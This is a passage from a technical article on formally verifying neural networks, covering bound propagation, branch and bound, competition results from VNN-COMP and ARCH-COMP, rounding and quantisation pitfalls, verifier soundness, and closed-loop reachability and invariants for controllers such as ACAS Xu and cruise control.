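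The solver then repairs one unit at a time. Raising b₁ to 2 makes the first unit consistent, but it forces x₁ = x₂ = 1, so b₂ is 0 and the second unit is still wrong. Raising b₂ to 0.5 fixes the second unit but pushes b₁ down to 1.5 or less, which breaks the first. When repairs keep failing, the solver splits on a unit, treating b₁ ≤ 0 and b₁ ≥ 0 as separate cases in which the unit is linear. The solver proves the claim if no case has a solution, and finds a counterexample if it reaches an assignment that makes every unit consistent.

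Earlier solvers of this type split every ReLU into two cases from the start, and *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) explains that the number of cases then grows exponentially. Reluplex splits a ReLU only when it has to. According to *DeepSafe* (2017), the ReLU conditions cause most of the difficulty, and Reluplex can often safely ignore many of them. It could therefore handle networks about ten times as large as earlier methods could, including the ACAS Xu networks.

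*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the original checks on ACAS Xu took between seconds and days, and that some never finished. The standard set now has ten properties, four of which apply to all 45 networks and six to one network each, which makes 186 problems. In 2025, three verifiers settled all of them with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. The prototype networks satisfied the property in 139 problems and violated it in 47, about a quarter of the total.

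### Bound propagation

Most leading verifiers now work by computing a guaranteed upper or lower bound on the output and comparing it with the limit. The simplest way to do this is interval arithmetic, which tracks the smallest and largest value that each quantity can take. In the small network, x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ both lie between −2 and 2. Each unit therefore outputs at most 2, and

`y ≤ 2 + 2 = 4`

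The bound is correct but too loose to prove that y stays below 2.5. y could reach 4 only if both units received 2 at once, which would require x₁ = 2. Interval arithmetic does not account for this because it bounds each unit separately, even though both depend on the same inputs.

Linear bounds keep track of the connection. For an input z between −2 and 2, the graph of relu(z) lies on or below the straight line from (−2, 0) to (2, 2):

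`relu(z) ≤ (z + 2)/2`

Applying this to both units gives

`y ≤ (x₁ + x₂ + 2)/2 + (x₁ − x₂ + 2)/2 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3`

The x₂ terms cancel, which is why the bound improves from 4 to 3. In general, if a unit's input lies between l < 0 and u > 0, the line is

`relu(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)`

If a unit's input is always positive or always negative, the unit is already linear, so the linear bounds introduce no error. The unit also needs a lower bound because a later layer may subtract its output. Any line αz with α between 0 and 1 is a valid lower bound.

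In a deeper network, the verifier substitutes such lines layer by layer until the bound depends only on the inputs and has the form c + a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ. To find the maximum of this expression over a box, it sets each input to the top of its range if the coefficient is positive and to the bottom if it is negative. This takes little more computation than running the network and suits graphics processors well.

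### Branch and bound

A bound of 3 still does not prove the claim, so the verifier divides the problem into smaller ones and bounds each separately. This is branch and bound. The verifier can divide the problem by the sign of a unit's input:

- If x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, the first unit outputs 0. The line for the second gives y ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 2)/2 ≤ 2, so this case needs no further work.
- If x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0, the first unit outputs x₁ + x₂. The bound is then 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1, which can be as high as 3, so the verifier splits on the second unit as well.
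  - If x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0, then y = 2x₁ ≤ 2.
  - If x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0, then y = x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2.

Three final cases were enough to prove the claim, although two units allow four combinations. The true maximum is 2, because the input x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 reaches it.

The alternative is to split the input box. The linear bound on y is about 1.33 for x₁ between −1 and 0, 1.8 for x₁ between 0 and 0.5, and 2.4 for x₁ between 0.5 and 1. All three are below 2.5, so this also proves the claim. Splitting the input box tends to suit networks with few inputs, such as those of ACAS Xu. For an image with thousands of pixels, splitting on units is usually more practical.

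The verifier α,β-CROWN combines these methods. Its α part adjusts the slopes of the lower lines to tighten the bounds, and its β part adds the conditions from each split to the calculation. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, report that it can process tens of thousands of subproblems at once on one graphics processor. The verifier accepts any function built from operations for which it has linear bounds, not just ReLU networks, so a user can include a formula for the vehicle's motion along with the network.

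Verifiers differ in what they guarantee. Interval arithmetic is sound (it never proves a false statement), but used alone it can't decide the claim about 2.5. A complete verifier reaches a yes or no if it has enough time and memory. Branch and bound on a ReLU network is complete if it can keep splitting until every unit has a known sign and then solve each remaining linear problem exactly. In practice it may run out of time and return "unknown", which is inconvenient but not wrong. An unsound tool is more dangerous because it can approve a false limit. It might evaluate the small network at a thousand random points, find no output above 1.9 and report that 1.95 is a safe limit.

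### How hard the problem is in theory

Deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete. This means a proposed counterexample is easy to check, but finding one is at least as hard as solving any of a large family of other problems, including 3-SAT. The 3-SAT problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false values for the variables satisfies every clause in a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C".

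The link between the two is short enough to give here. Let an input of 1 stand for true and 0 for false. The clause "A or B or not C" becomes the unit

`relu(c − a − b)`

which outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. Define y₁ as 1 minus the sum of all these units, so that y₁ reaches 1 only if every clause is true. The inputs could also take values such as 0.5, so a second output adds up relu(x) − relu(2x − 1) over all inputs x. Between 0 and 1 this expression is zero only at the two ends. The formula therefore has a solution exactly when some input gives y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0. A verifier that could settle this question quickly for every network could solve every 3-SAT problem quickly.

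The result concerns the worst case, and many useful networks are far from it. In the cruise controller with two inputs and 50 hidden units, for example, each unit switches on or off along a straight line in the plane of gap and closing speed. Fifty lines divide a plane into at most 1,276 pieces, so most of the 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) on-off combinations never occur. The acceleration is a linear function on each piece, so a computer can check every piece within seconds.

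NP-completeness also does not prove that verification needs exponential time. The Exponential Time Hypothesis supported that conclusion until OpenAI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026. The encoding above uses one unit per clause and two per variable, so a verifier that ran in subexponential time in the number of units would also have solved 3-SAT in subexponential time, which the hypothesis ruled out. The refutation leaves such lower bounds without support but does not affect NP-completeness. The new 3-SAT algorithm doesn't directly provide a faster verifier, because translating a network into a 3-SAT formula requires encoding its arithmetic bit by bit, which greatly increases the number of variables.

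### What verifiers can do in practice

The best public measurements come from VNN-COMP, an annual competition that began in 2020. Each problem consists of a network, an input region, an output condition and a time limit. Related problems form a benchmark, and their time limits normally total at most six hours. Teams choose among cloud machines of equal cost, and the organisers run every tool themselves.

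A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and nothing for a timeout or "unknown". It loses 150 points for a wrong answer, so guessing raises its expected score only if it is right more than about 94% of the time. The organisers rescale the scores on each benchmark so that the best tool receives 100.

The 2025 competition ranked seven tools on 16 main benchmarks with 2,699 problems. α,β-CROWN won with 1,566.9 points out of 1,600. The July 2026 round had 13 tools and 24 main benchmarks with 3,373 problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that α,β-CROWN won again. The table gives each tool's place and the number of main problems it solved. Wrong answers include missing or invalid counterexamples.

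| Tool | 2025 place | Solved | Wrong | 2026 place | Solved | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 2,575 | 0 | 1 | 3,164 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | – | – | – | 2 | 3,108 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 3 | 2,092 | 0 | 3 | 2,679 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 2 | 2,437 | 5 | 4 | 2,637 | 94 |
| NNV | 5 | 1,101 | 0 | 5 | 1,991 | 0 |
| CORA | 4 | 1,872 | 2 | 6 | 1,776 | 1 |
| nnenum | 6 | 1,596 | 0 | 11 | 1,378 | 58 |
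| SobolBox | 7 | 1,439 | 55 | 12 | 559 | 2 |

The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 95% of the problems in 2025 and 94% in 2026. A single benchmark with tiny networks raised both shares, because it supplied 1,080 problems each year and the tool solved all of them. Without that benchmark, the shares are 92% and 91%. The two years used different sets of problems, so the small drop does not mean the tool got worse.

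Vibecheck, a newcomer, finished less than 3% behind the winner and gave no wrong answers on the main benchmarks. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University made it in two months with Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, using mostly the model Opus 4.8.

Results for individual benchmarks show that size is a poor guide to difficulty. These are the winner's results from 2026:

| Benchmark | Weights per network | Solved |
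|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | 18 of 18 |
| Image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 of 200 |

The verifier solved every VGG-16 problem, even though VGG-16 has about 2,000 times as many weights as the transformers. Some of these problems allow only a single pixel to change, which leaves most units with a fixed sign. The transformer benchmark excludes problems that a basic method could already solve. Transformers also multiply quantities that both depend on the input, and straight lines approximate these products less well than they approximate a ReLU.

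The transformers in the benchmark have two or three layers, and their designers simplified them to make verification feasible. The language models behind current agents are also transformers, but they are far larger, with billions of weights, and no competition result suggests that verifiers are close to handling them.

Another benchmark shows that the difficulty of verifying a network depends on how it is built as well as on what it computes. The benchmark was made with a tool called ReluSplitter, which rewrites networks from an older benchmark so that they compute the same function but have more units whose sign is undetermined. In 2025 α,β-CROWN solved 78% of these problems, and in 2026 it solved all 120 in a new selection. A developer who wants to prove limits on a network's outputs therefore has some reason to choose its structure and training to suit the verifier.

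### How much of the input space a proof covers

A proof about ACAS Xu covers every encounter of a certain kind, because its inputs are physical quantities and an engineer can write down their ranges. Images are different. Nobody can list the pixel values of all pictures that contain a pedestrian, so researchers usually prove local robustness instead. For a given image x and a small number ε, this means:

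`if every pixel of x′ differs from x by at most ε, then x′ gets the same label as x`

In the transformer benchmark, ε is 1/255, which is one step in the brightness of a colour in an ordinary digital image. Another benchmark covers only tiny movements of a camera in a room, such as a shift of a hundredth of a millimetre. Such a proof rules out a particular kind of sudden change near one known picture. It does not cover the next picture the camera takes unless that picture falls in the same small region.

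The safeNLP benchmark applies verification to language in a limited way. In one of its tasks, a small classifier must recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. The designers take such a question, generate variants with the same meaning, and use an existing language model to turn each variant into a list of numbers. The input region is the smallest box that contains these lists, and the verifier checks whether the classifier labels every point in the box correctly. In 2026 this property held for 418 boxes and failed for 662.

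Both counterexamples and proofs are hard to interpret. A counterexample may be a point that no actual sentence produces, and a proof may not cover paraphrases that the designers did not think of, since these can fall outside the box. The proof also doesn't cover the language model that produces the numbers. Kaulen and colleagues include the designers' suggestion that verified classifiers could act as filters in front of larger systems. This use is plausible, but a guarantee about boxes of numbers is weaker than a guarantee about meanings.

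Since 2026 the competition's format has allowed specifications with conditions that involve several runs of one network. For the cruise controller, such a condition could require that, at the same closing speed, a shorter gap never leads to a higher acceleration. A new benchmark tested whether ACAS Xu networks are monotonic, and α,β-CROWN found a counterexample for each of its 50 problems.

### Exact proofs and rounded arithmetic

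Many verifiers reason about real numbers, which have unlimited precision. Computers round. The common 32-bit format stores about seven significant digits, and near 100 million the numbers it can represent are 8 apart. This can make a correct proof useless. Suppose the last part of a cruise controller computes

`a = relu(x + 100,000,000) − 100,000,000`

where x is the acceleration chosen by the earlier layers and lies between −3.9 and −3.1. In exact arithmetic a equals x, so a verifier can prove that the car always brakes by at least 3 metres per second squared. In 32-bit arithmetic x + 100,000,000 rounds to 100,000,000. The result is a = 0, and the car does not brake at all.

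Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a network, but a malicious developer could build one. A proof that the controller always brakes therefore rules out a backdoor only if it covers the arithmetic the car actually uses.

The order of operations also matters. Adding 100,000,000 to x and then subtracting it gives 0, but cancelling the two large numbers first and then adding x gives x. Graphics processors split long sums into parts and may combine them in different orders. The organisers of the 2025 competition saw a milder form of this problem, where some counterexamples violated the property on one machine but not on another.

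They responded by scoring the results twice, once strictly and once with a tolerance of one millionth when checking counterexamples. With the tolerance, SobolBox's wrong answers rose from 55 to 437. The strict scoring determined the official ranking. On a benchmark of 200 image problems, it credited NNV with 190 proofs and α,β-CROWN with 29 counterexamples, so at least 19 problems had both an accepted proof and an accepted counterexample, which contradict each other. With the tolerance, 19 of NNV's proofs counted as wrong, possibly because one of NNV's methods gives only probabilistic guarantees. This benchmark accounted for 32 of the 33 points α,β-CROWN was missing, so the official ranking understated its lead.

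For 2026 the organisers introduced a fixed software environment for running each counterexample. The input must lie exactly within the stated region. If the output breaks the condition only when a tolerance of 0.0001 is allowed, the tool still receives its points, but the counterexample doesn't count against another tool's proof. This happened on a benchmark for adaptive cruise control with 50 problems. α,β-CROWN received credit for 34 proofs and Vibecheck for 17 counterexamples, a total of 51, so at least one problem again had both a proof and a counterexample. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed environment makes such borderline results reproducible but cannot settle which answer is right on other hardware.

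For most networks the rounding errors are small, and a safety margin can cover them. If the requirement is an acceleration of at most −3, the developer can prove a limit of −3.01 and show separately that rounding never changes the result by more than 0.01. The second step is essential, as the example with 100 million shows.

The verifier's own calculations can also have rounding errors. The original Reluplex used floating-point arithmetic for speed, and α,β-CROWN runs in 32-bit or 64-bit precision. A verifier can prevent these errors from making a bound too tight by rounding every upper bound up and every lower bound down. PyRAT's developers say it is sound for floating-point arithmetic when it runs on a CPU.

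### Compressed networks

Developers often quantise a network before deployment, storing its weights with fewer bits to save memory and time. This produces a different function, so a proof about the original network doesn't automatically apply to the quantised one.

How much can change is easy to estimate for the cruise controller. Its output is a weighted sum of 50 units. If no unit outputs more than 2 and quantisation shifts each output weight by at most 0.005, the acceleration can shift by up to

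`50 × 2 × 0.005 = 0.5`

A proof that the original network's output never exceeds −3.5 still guarantees that the changed network's output never exceeds −3, but a proven limit of −3.4 is too weak to guarantee this. Rounding the first layer's weights would add more error.

Verifying the quantised network itself is safer. Alternatively, a verifier can prove the property for every set of weights within a given distance of the original ones, which the latest version of NNV supports. If the quantised weights lie within that distance, the proof covers them too. An integrity check will at least distinguish the quantised file from the one the verifier examined.

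One benchmark in the competition uses a traffic-sign classifier quantised so heavily that most of its weights are either −1 or 1. In 2025, α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 43 of the benchmark's 45 problems, and no tool proved the property in any of them. Since almost all of the properties were false, these results provide little evidence about how hard it is to prove true ones for such networks.

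### Errors in the verifier

Verifiers are complicated programs, and some of their proofs are wrong. False proofs are harder to detect than false counterexamples, because anyone can test a proposed counterexample by running the network on it, while a verifier may report a proof without giving any evidence that others can check.

SoundnessBench, one of the competition's tests, checks whether verifiers claim to prove false properties. Its designers train networks with hidden counterexamples that ordinary search methods rarely find. In 2025, all 50 of its properties had such counterexamples. α,β-CROWN found every one, while NeuralSAT reported 12 proofs and CORA 18. The designers consider such reports a likely sign of a bug. The strict official scoring still awarded points for these 30 proofs, and only the scoring with a tolerance counted them as wrong.

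The usual way to detect errors in verifiers is to compare their results, but this fails when no tool finds a counterexample. In 2026 the tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, while the overall winner reported 123. ACT placed tenth overall and solved only 49 of the 200 CIFAR-100 problems. Its transformer proofs may all be correct, but the transformer benchmark's designers had filtered out most problems with known counterexamples, and they warn that the benchmark may not expose unsound verifiers.

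### Proofs that another program can check

A verifier can avoid asking for this trust by writing out its proof in a form that a much simpler program can check. For the small network with two units, such a certificate would list the two splits and the bound for each of the three final cases. The checker would confirm that:

1. every split includes both possible signs, so that the cases cover the whole region;
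2. each bound follows from the network's weights and the inequalities for that case;
3. each bound is below 2.5.

The checker can use exact fractions to check the certificate, so rounding in the verifier no longer matters. It also doesn't matter how the verifier found the proof, or whether a person or an AI wrote it. If the checker is correct, a bug in the verifier can produce a certificate that fails the check, but not a false proof that passes. The checker is short enough for people to review closely.

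Research on generating such proofs is growing. The organisers of VNN-COMP call requiring them a longer-term goal, but the 2026 rules did not require them. One obstacle is size, because a certificate needs an entry for every final case and a difficult problem can have an enormous number of cases. Theory suggests that better engineering won't remove this obstacle entirely. A false property of a ReLU network always has a short counterexample, but most computer scientists expect that some true properties have no short proof in any format.

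A certificate also proves only the statement it contains. If that statement describes the network in real-number arithmetic, the certificate in the rounding example is valid even though the car fails to brake. The statement therefore has to include the rounding of the deployed arithmetic or a proven limit on its effect. It must also identify the exact weights, so that a machine can check the certificate against a file before loading it.

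## Proving limits over a run of fixed length

A controller can obey a proven limit on every output and still cause a collision. Suppose the cruise controller always brakes by at least 3 metres per second squared when the gap is between 5 and 20 metres and the closing speed is between 2 and 10 metres per second. If the car brakes at exactly 3 from a closing speed of 10, the gap shrinks by 10²/(2 × 3) ≈ 16.7 metres before the car stops gaining on the vehicle ahead. A starting gap of 20 metres is enough to avoid a crash, but 10 metres is not. The limit also doesn't apply at closing speeds below 2, where the controller might speed up again.

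The outcome of a run depends on the plant, the physical system that the policy steers. The policy and the plant form a closed loop, in which each of the policy's outputs changes the plant's state and the new state becomes the policy's next input.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the prototype's networks together with the motion of both aircraft. They assumed that the sensors were perfect, that the controlled aircraft followed every advisory instantly, and that the intruder flew straight at constant speed. The system still caused near collisions, in which the aircraft came within 500 feet of each other horizontally at the same altitude. In one case, the controlled aircraft was already moving clear of a faster intruder behind it, and the network turned it back into the intruder's path. A rule that the network must command a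 turn when an intruder is straight ahead does not prevent this.

### One cycle of reachability analysis

The reachable set contains every state that the closed loop can enter from given starting states. Computing it exactly is rarely possible, so reachability analysis computes a larger set that is certain to contain it. The analysis runs in a cycle:

1. Take a set of states, at first the starting states.
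2. Bound the network's outputs over that set, for example with linear bounds.
3. Put the states and outputs through the plant's equations to obtain a set that contains every possible next state.
4. Compare the new set with the unsafe states. If they don't overlap, return to step 2 with the new set.

If the sets contain no unsafe states up to the chosen time limit, called the horizon, then every run from the starting states is safe up to that point. If they do contain unsafe states, the question is undecided, because the system may never enter those states.

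A simple version of the cruise controller shows how the cycle works. The vehicle ahead drives at constant speed, and the controller acts once a second:

`new gap = gap − closing speed`
`new closing speed = closing speed + acceleration`

Suppose the trained network outputs an acceleration of −0.3 times the closing speed. The starting gap is 40 to 41 metres and the starting closing speed is 9 to 10 metres per second. The acceleration then lies between −3 and −2.7. Adding the ranges gives a new closing speed between 9 − 3 = 6 and 10 − 2.7 = 7.3.

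The actual range is narrower, 6.3 to 7, because every closing speed falls by exactly 30%. A value of 6 would require a car closing at 9 to brake as hard as one closing at 10. The error feeds into the next cycle and grows:

| Seconds | Gap, computed | Gap, actual | Closing speed, computed | Closing speed, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 to 32 | 30 to 32 | 6 to 7.3 | 6.3 to 7 |
| 2 | 22.7 to 26 | 23 to 25.7 | 3.8 to 5.5 | 4.4 to 4.9 |
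| 4 | 12.8 to 20.0 | 14.7 to 18.2 | 0.9 to 3.7 | 2.2 to 2.4 |
| 8 | −1.8 to 23.1 | 8.6 to 12.7 | −3.5 to 4.6 | 0.5 to 0.6 |

The computed range of closing speeds widens by 30% a second while the actual range shrinks by 30%. After eight seconds the analysis can no longer rule out a collision, although the actual gap never falls below 6.6 metres.

A real vehicle also moves between the controller's decisions, so step 3 has to enclose all the states the vehicle passes through until the next decision. Otherwise, the analysis could miss a brief collision.

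### Keeping the sets small

One remedy is to bound the network and the plant's equations as a single function, as Li and colleagues describe for α,β-CROWN. In the example, the closing speed plus −0.3 times the closing speed then simplifies to 0.7 times the closing speed, which removes the error.

If the analysis passes only a box of separate ranges to the next cycle, it still loses the relationships between the quantities. For example, if the plant rotates a square set of states by 45 degrees at each step, the smallest upright box around the rotated square has sides 1.41 times as long. After eight steps the true set is back where it started, but the sides of the computed box are 16 times as long. According to the survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), this growth, called the wrapping effect, often made errors compound rapidly when researchers simply chained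 a network analysis to a plant analysis.

A zonotope avoids this for linear motion. It describes a set as a centre c plus a combination of fixed vectors:

`x = c + α₁g₁ + … + αₖgₖ`, with each α between −1 and 1

In the cruise-control example, the starting set has centre (40.5, 9.5) and vectors (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5), with the gap written first. One second later, the centre is (31, 6.65) and the vectors are (0.5, 0) and (−0.5, 0.35). The second vector now affects both quantities because a car closing faster also has a smaller gap. Repeating the calculation gives exactly the "actual" columns of the table.

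Zonotopes still grow when the system isn't linear. For each ReLU unit that may be on or off, the analysis must add a vector to cover the error of the straight-line bounds. Polynomial zonotopes allow products and powers of the α's, so they can also represent curved sets.

A Taylor model instead writes the state at time t as a polynomial in the starting state x₀ and t, plus an error e that lies in a known interval:

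`x(t) = p(x₀, t) + e`

The polynomial keeps track of how each quantity depends on the start, and only e grows like a box.

*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) compared these choices on systems that move in discrete steps. The paper's tool, CLIPPER, can analyse a whole run as one large function, but it reports each reachable set as a box, while the established tool CORA uses polynomial zonotopes. On a model of a steered vehicle, CORA took 13 seconds and CLIPPER took 79, probably because turning rotates the set. On a model of an aircraft with 12 state variables, CLIPPER finished in 15 seconds, while CORA reached no result.

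Splitting the starting set into pieces helps with every representation, just as splitting the input box helps with a single output. The number of pieces can grow quickly, since halving the range of each of 12 variables produces 4,096 pieces. CLIPPER can also split a set partway through a run, where the error has built up. When both methods used 96 pieces, this produced final sets 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than splitting only the starting set.

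### Working backwards from the unsafe states

The analysis can also start from the unsafe states and ask which earlier states lead there. In the cruise-control example, a collision means a gap of zero or less. A car will collide within four seconds if its gap is at most

`(1 + 0.7 + 0.49 + 0.343) × closing speed = 2.533 × closing speed`

The crude boxes in the table show that after four seconds the gap is at least 12.8 metres and the closing speed is at most 3.7 metres per second. Since 2.533 × 3.7 is about 9.4, which is less than 12.8, no car in that box can collide in the next four seconds. Combining four forward steps with four backward steps therefore proves that the eight-second run is safe, which eight forward steps with the same boxes could not do.

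Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026), in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, combine the two directions in this way for networks and nonlinear plants. Wind or other disturbances can make the next state uncertain, so the backward part depends on the specification:

- To prove that the system avoids unsafe states, FABRIC computes every state from which it *may* enter them. This set can be too large but not too small, and the forward set must not touch it.
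- To prove that the system reaches a goal, FABRIC computes states from which it *must* do so. This set can be too small but not too large, and the forward set must lie entirely inside it.

Backward steps are harder because the analysis must find the inputs that lead to a given result. For unsafe states, FABRIC starts with the system's whole operating range and computes a box that contains all their predecessors. It then repeats the calculation inside that box, where its bounds are tighter. For goals, it samples states, proposes a box of those that seem to reach the goal, and uses forward analysis to confirm that every state in the box does.

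Whether FABRIC is faster than forward analysis depends on the system. For the steered vehicle with the largest network tested, forward analysis took 2,928 seconds to prove in one run that the vehicle reaches its goal and avoids the unsafe states. FABRIC, using 47 forward steps and 3 backward ones, took 385 seconds for the goal property and 409 for the safety property, which made it 3.7 times as fast overall. On a model of an aircraft's orientation, FABRIC took about twice as long as forward analysis.

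Bak and Tran also worked backwards, but they rounded the networks' inputs to a grid so that they could run a network on each grid point instead of bounding the networks. Starting from about 1.27 million groups of near-collision states, they found a dangerous encounter within a minute and confirmed it on the original networks without rounding.

Random testing is much less effective at this. Bak and Tran found an average of 17 near collisions per batch of 1.5 million simulated encounters at equal altitude. Across 100 such batches, the aircraft using the system never flew faster than 452 feet per second in a near collision, while the backward search found a case in which it flew at 882.

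With the aircraft's speed restricted to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, proving the system safe took 32 minutes. The proof applies only to the version with rounded inputs, so a manufacturer would have to build the same rounding into the aircraft.

### The 2026 competition

ARCH-COMP, an annual competition, tests tools for closed-loop verification on shared problems. Its organisers run all the tools on the same hardware but don't rank them. The 2026 competition had four tools and 12 benchmarks, with horizons between 0.4 and 40 seconds. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, note that no network had more than a thousand units or more than five hidden layers. Tools that verify single outputs have handled far larger networks.

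Each benchmark contains one or more instances, which combine a controller, a starting set and a specification. These are the results that each tool reported:

| Tool | Instances | Verified | Violated | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | 23 | 14 | 7 | 2 |
| CROWN-Reach | 22 | 14 | 7 | 1 |
| JuliaReach | 17 | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| immrax | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

CORA verified one of its 14 benchmarks, a cart that balances a pole, only for a reduced set of starting states. It cut the range of each of the four variables to 40% of the original, leaving 2.6% of the volume. The controller acts every 0.02 seconds for 10 seconds, so errors can build up over 500 cycles. CROWN-Reach could not decide this benchmark.

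An undecided result often reflects the tool more than the controller. CORA could not settle one double-pendulum instance, but CROWN-Reach verified it in 67 seconds by splitting the starting set into 225 pieces, and JuliaReach verified it in 14 minutes with 72 pieces. For a small drone with 12 state variables, CORA needed 33 seconds, while CROWN-Reach needed 1,024 pieces and almost an hour.

The results from CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach never conflicted. To show a violation, CORA first searches for a violating run by simulation, then encloses that run with reachability analysis to check that the violation isn't a product of the simulation's numerical errors. The immrax result is less clear because its table lists the aircraft-orientation benchmark as violated, while the accompanying text describes it as verified by the tool.

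#### Aircraft advisories

VerticalCAS, a relative of ACAS Xu, uses nine small networks to advise a pilot every second whether to climb or descend. In the benchmark, the aircraft starts 129 to 133 feet above an intruder, is descending, and must stay more than 100 feet from it vertically for ten seconds. The pilot has some choice in how strongly to respond to an advisory, and the tools tested two assumptions about that choice.

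| Initial descent (feet per second) | Middle response | Worst response |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 | Verified | Verified |
| 22.5 | Verified | Violated |
| 25.5 | Violated | Violated |
| 28.5 | Violated | Violated |

At 22.5 feet per second, the result depends on the pilot. At the two highest rates, no advisory could have met the specification. The strongest upward acceleration in the model is a third of gravity, about 10.7 feet per second squared. Starting 129 feet above the intruder and descending at 25.5, an aircraft that pulls up this hard from the first moment is still only

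`129 − 2 × 25.5 + ½ × 10.7 × 2² ≈ 99.5`

feet above it after two seconds. These violations therefore reveal nothing about the quality of the networks. The starting conditions made the requirement impossible.

#### Spacecraft docking

In the docking benchmark, a network steers a spacecraft towards another for 40 seconds. The spacecraft must keep below a speed limit that falls as it gets closer. Simulated runs looked stable, but the set CORA computed grew so much that CORA could not verify the limit. JuliaReach verified it only after the range of starting velocities was halved in both directions, and no tool has verified it for the full range.

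Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the speed limit, which is the only nonlinear specification in the competition. The starting set also leaves very little room for error. At its nearest corner, the limit is about 0.403 metres per second and the fastest starting speed is about 0.396, so an analysis that overestimates the speed there by 2% cannot verify the limit. CORA's rapidly growing set suggests that accumulated error also matters.

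#### Navigation and training

The navigation benchmark has two controllers, each with two hidden layers of 64 units. Both must steer a robot around an obstacle and have it in a goal area after six seconds. One controller had standard training, and the other had set-based training, which adjusts the weights using whole sets of possible inputs instead of single points.

CORA took 411.6 seconds to verify the first controller, about 180 times as long as the 2.3 seconds it took for the second. CROWN-Reach took 134.9 seconds for the first, using 640 pieces, and 22.5 seconds for the second, using 25. JuliaReach verified only the second.

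Wendl, Koller and colleagues (2024) explain in *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning* that this training keeps the sets smaller as they pass through the network, which makes the analysis less conservative. The results from CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach show that the training helps tools other than CORA. This matters because some of CORA's developers also created the training method, so it might have suited their own tool best. A single pair of controllers isn't enough to establish how large the benefit usually is.

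### The same weights with different verdicts

A proof of this kind applies to one model of the plant and of how the network connects to it. This matters in the single-pendulum benchmark, where the controller must bring the pendulum's angle into a safe range within half a second and keep it there until one second has passed.

CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach verified this for a controller that reads the angle every 0.05 seconds and holds its output in between. The fourth tool, immrax, models the network as responding continuously. In that model the same controller fails, and a simulated run from one corner of the starting set enters the safe range too late. *Closing the Loop*, by Akinwande and colleagues, replaces the pendulum's continuous motion with jumps of 0.05 seconds and lists the specification as one that does not hold. Only the first model, with its sampled angle and held output, matches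 a device that samples its sensor at fixed intervals, so an engineer has to know how the hardware works before choosing which result to rely on.

The starting states and the time horizon limit a proof just as strictly. In the competition's cruise-control benchmark, the car ahead starts 79 to 100 metres away at 32 to 32.2 metres per second, and the following car starts at 30 to 30.2 metres per second. The car ahead then brakes with a fixed command of −2. All four tools proved that the following car keeps a safe distance for five seconds. The proofs do not cover harder braking or anything after those five seconds.

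An analyst can cover more starting states by running more proofs. Covering all speeds from 0 to 40 metres per second for both cars, in steps of 0.2, would take 40,000 such proofs. JuliaReach needed half a second for this one, so the whole set might take under six hours if each took equally long, although some of those starts would be unsafe with any controller. Proving limits over a longer run is harder, because every extra second adds cycles in which the sets can grow, and a proof over a fixed number of cycles doesn't cover the driving after them, which may continue for years.

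## Proving limits for unlimited time, and the world model they need

An invariant is a condition that, once true, stays true at every later step. Using one extends a proof about a closed loop to unlimited time.

### Induction with an invariant

To prove that a system never enters an unsafe state, an analyst looks for a set of states S with three properties:

1. Every starting state is in S.
2. From every state in S, the next step leads to a state in S.
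3. S contains no unsafe state.

The system starts in S, so it is in S after one step, then after two, and so on without end. The analysis examines only a single step, so its errors cannot build up.

In the simplified cruise controller of the previous section, the gap shrinks each second by the closing speed v, and v then falls by 30%. The obvious choice for S is every state with a positive gap, but it lacks property 2. With a gap of 5 metres and a closing speed of 10, the cars collide within the next second. S has to leave out the states from which a crash will follow later. Before this controller matches the speed of the vehicle ahead, it uses up v + 0.7v + 0.49v + … = v/0.3 metres, which suggests the set

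`v ≥ 0 and gap − v/0.3 ≥ 6`

The worst starting state has a gap of 40 and a closing speed of 10, which gives 40 − 33.3 = 6.7, so every start is in S. One second later the left side of the second condition is

`(gap − v) − 0.7v/0.3 = gap − v/0.3`

It has not changed, and 0.7v is still not negative, so the new state is in S too. Every state in S has a gap of at least 6 metres, so the car never hits the vehicle ahead. The forward analysis with boxes, by contrast, could no longer rule out a collision after eight seconds.

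A trained network won't output exactly −0.3v. The proof also works for any acceleration a with

`−v ≤ a ≤ −0.3v`

Braking harder than 0.3v only increases gap − v/0.3, and the limit of −v keeps the closing speed from becoming negative. A verifier can check this condition over all gaps up to 41 metres and closing speeds up to 10, because neither quantity rises above its starting range. This reduces the question about unlimited time to one about a single output, which existing verifiers can answer, although finding S remains the hard part.

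### Barrier certificates

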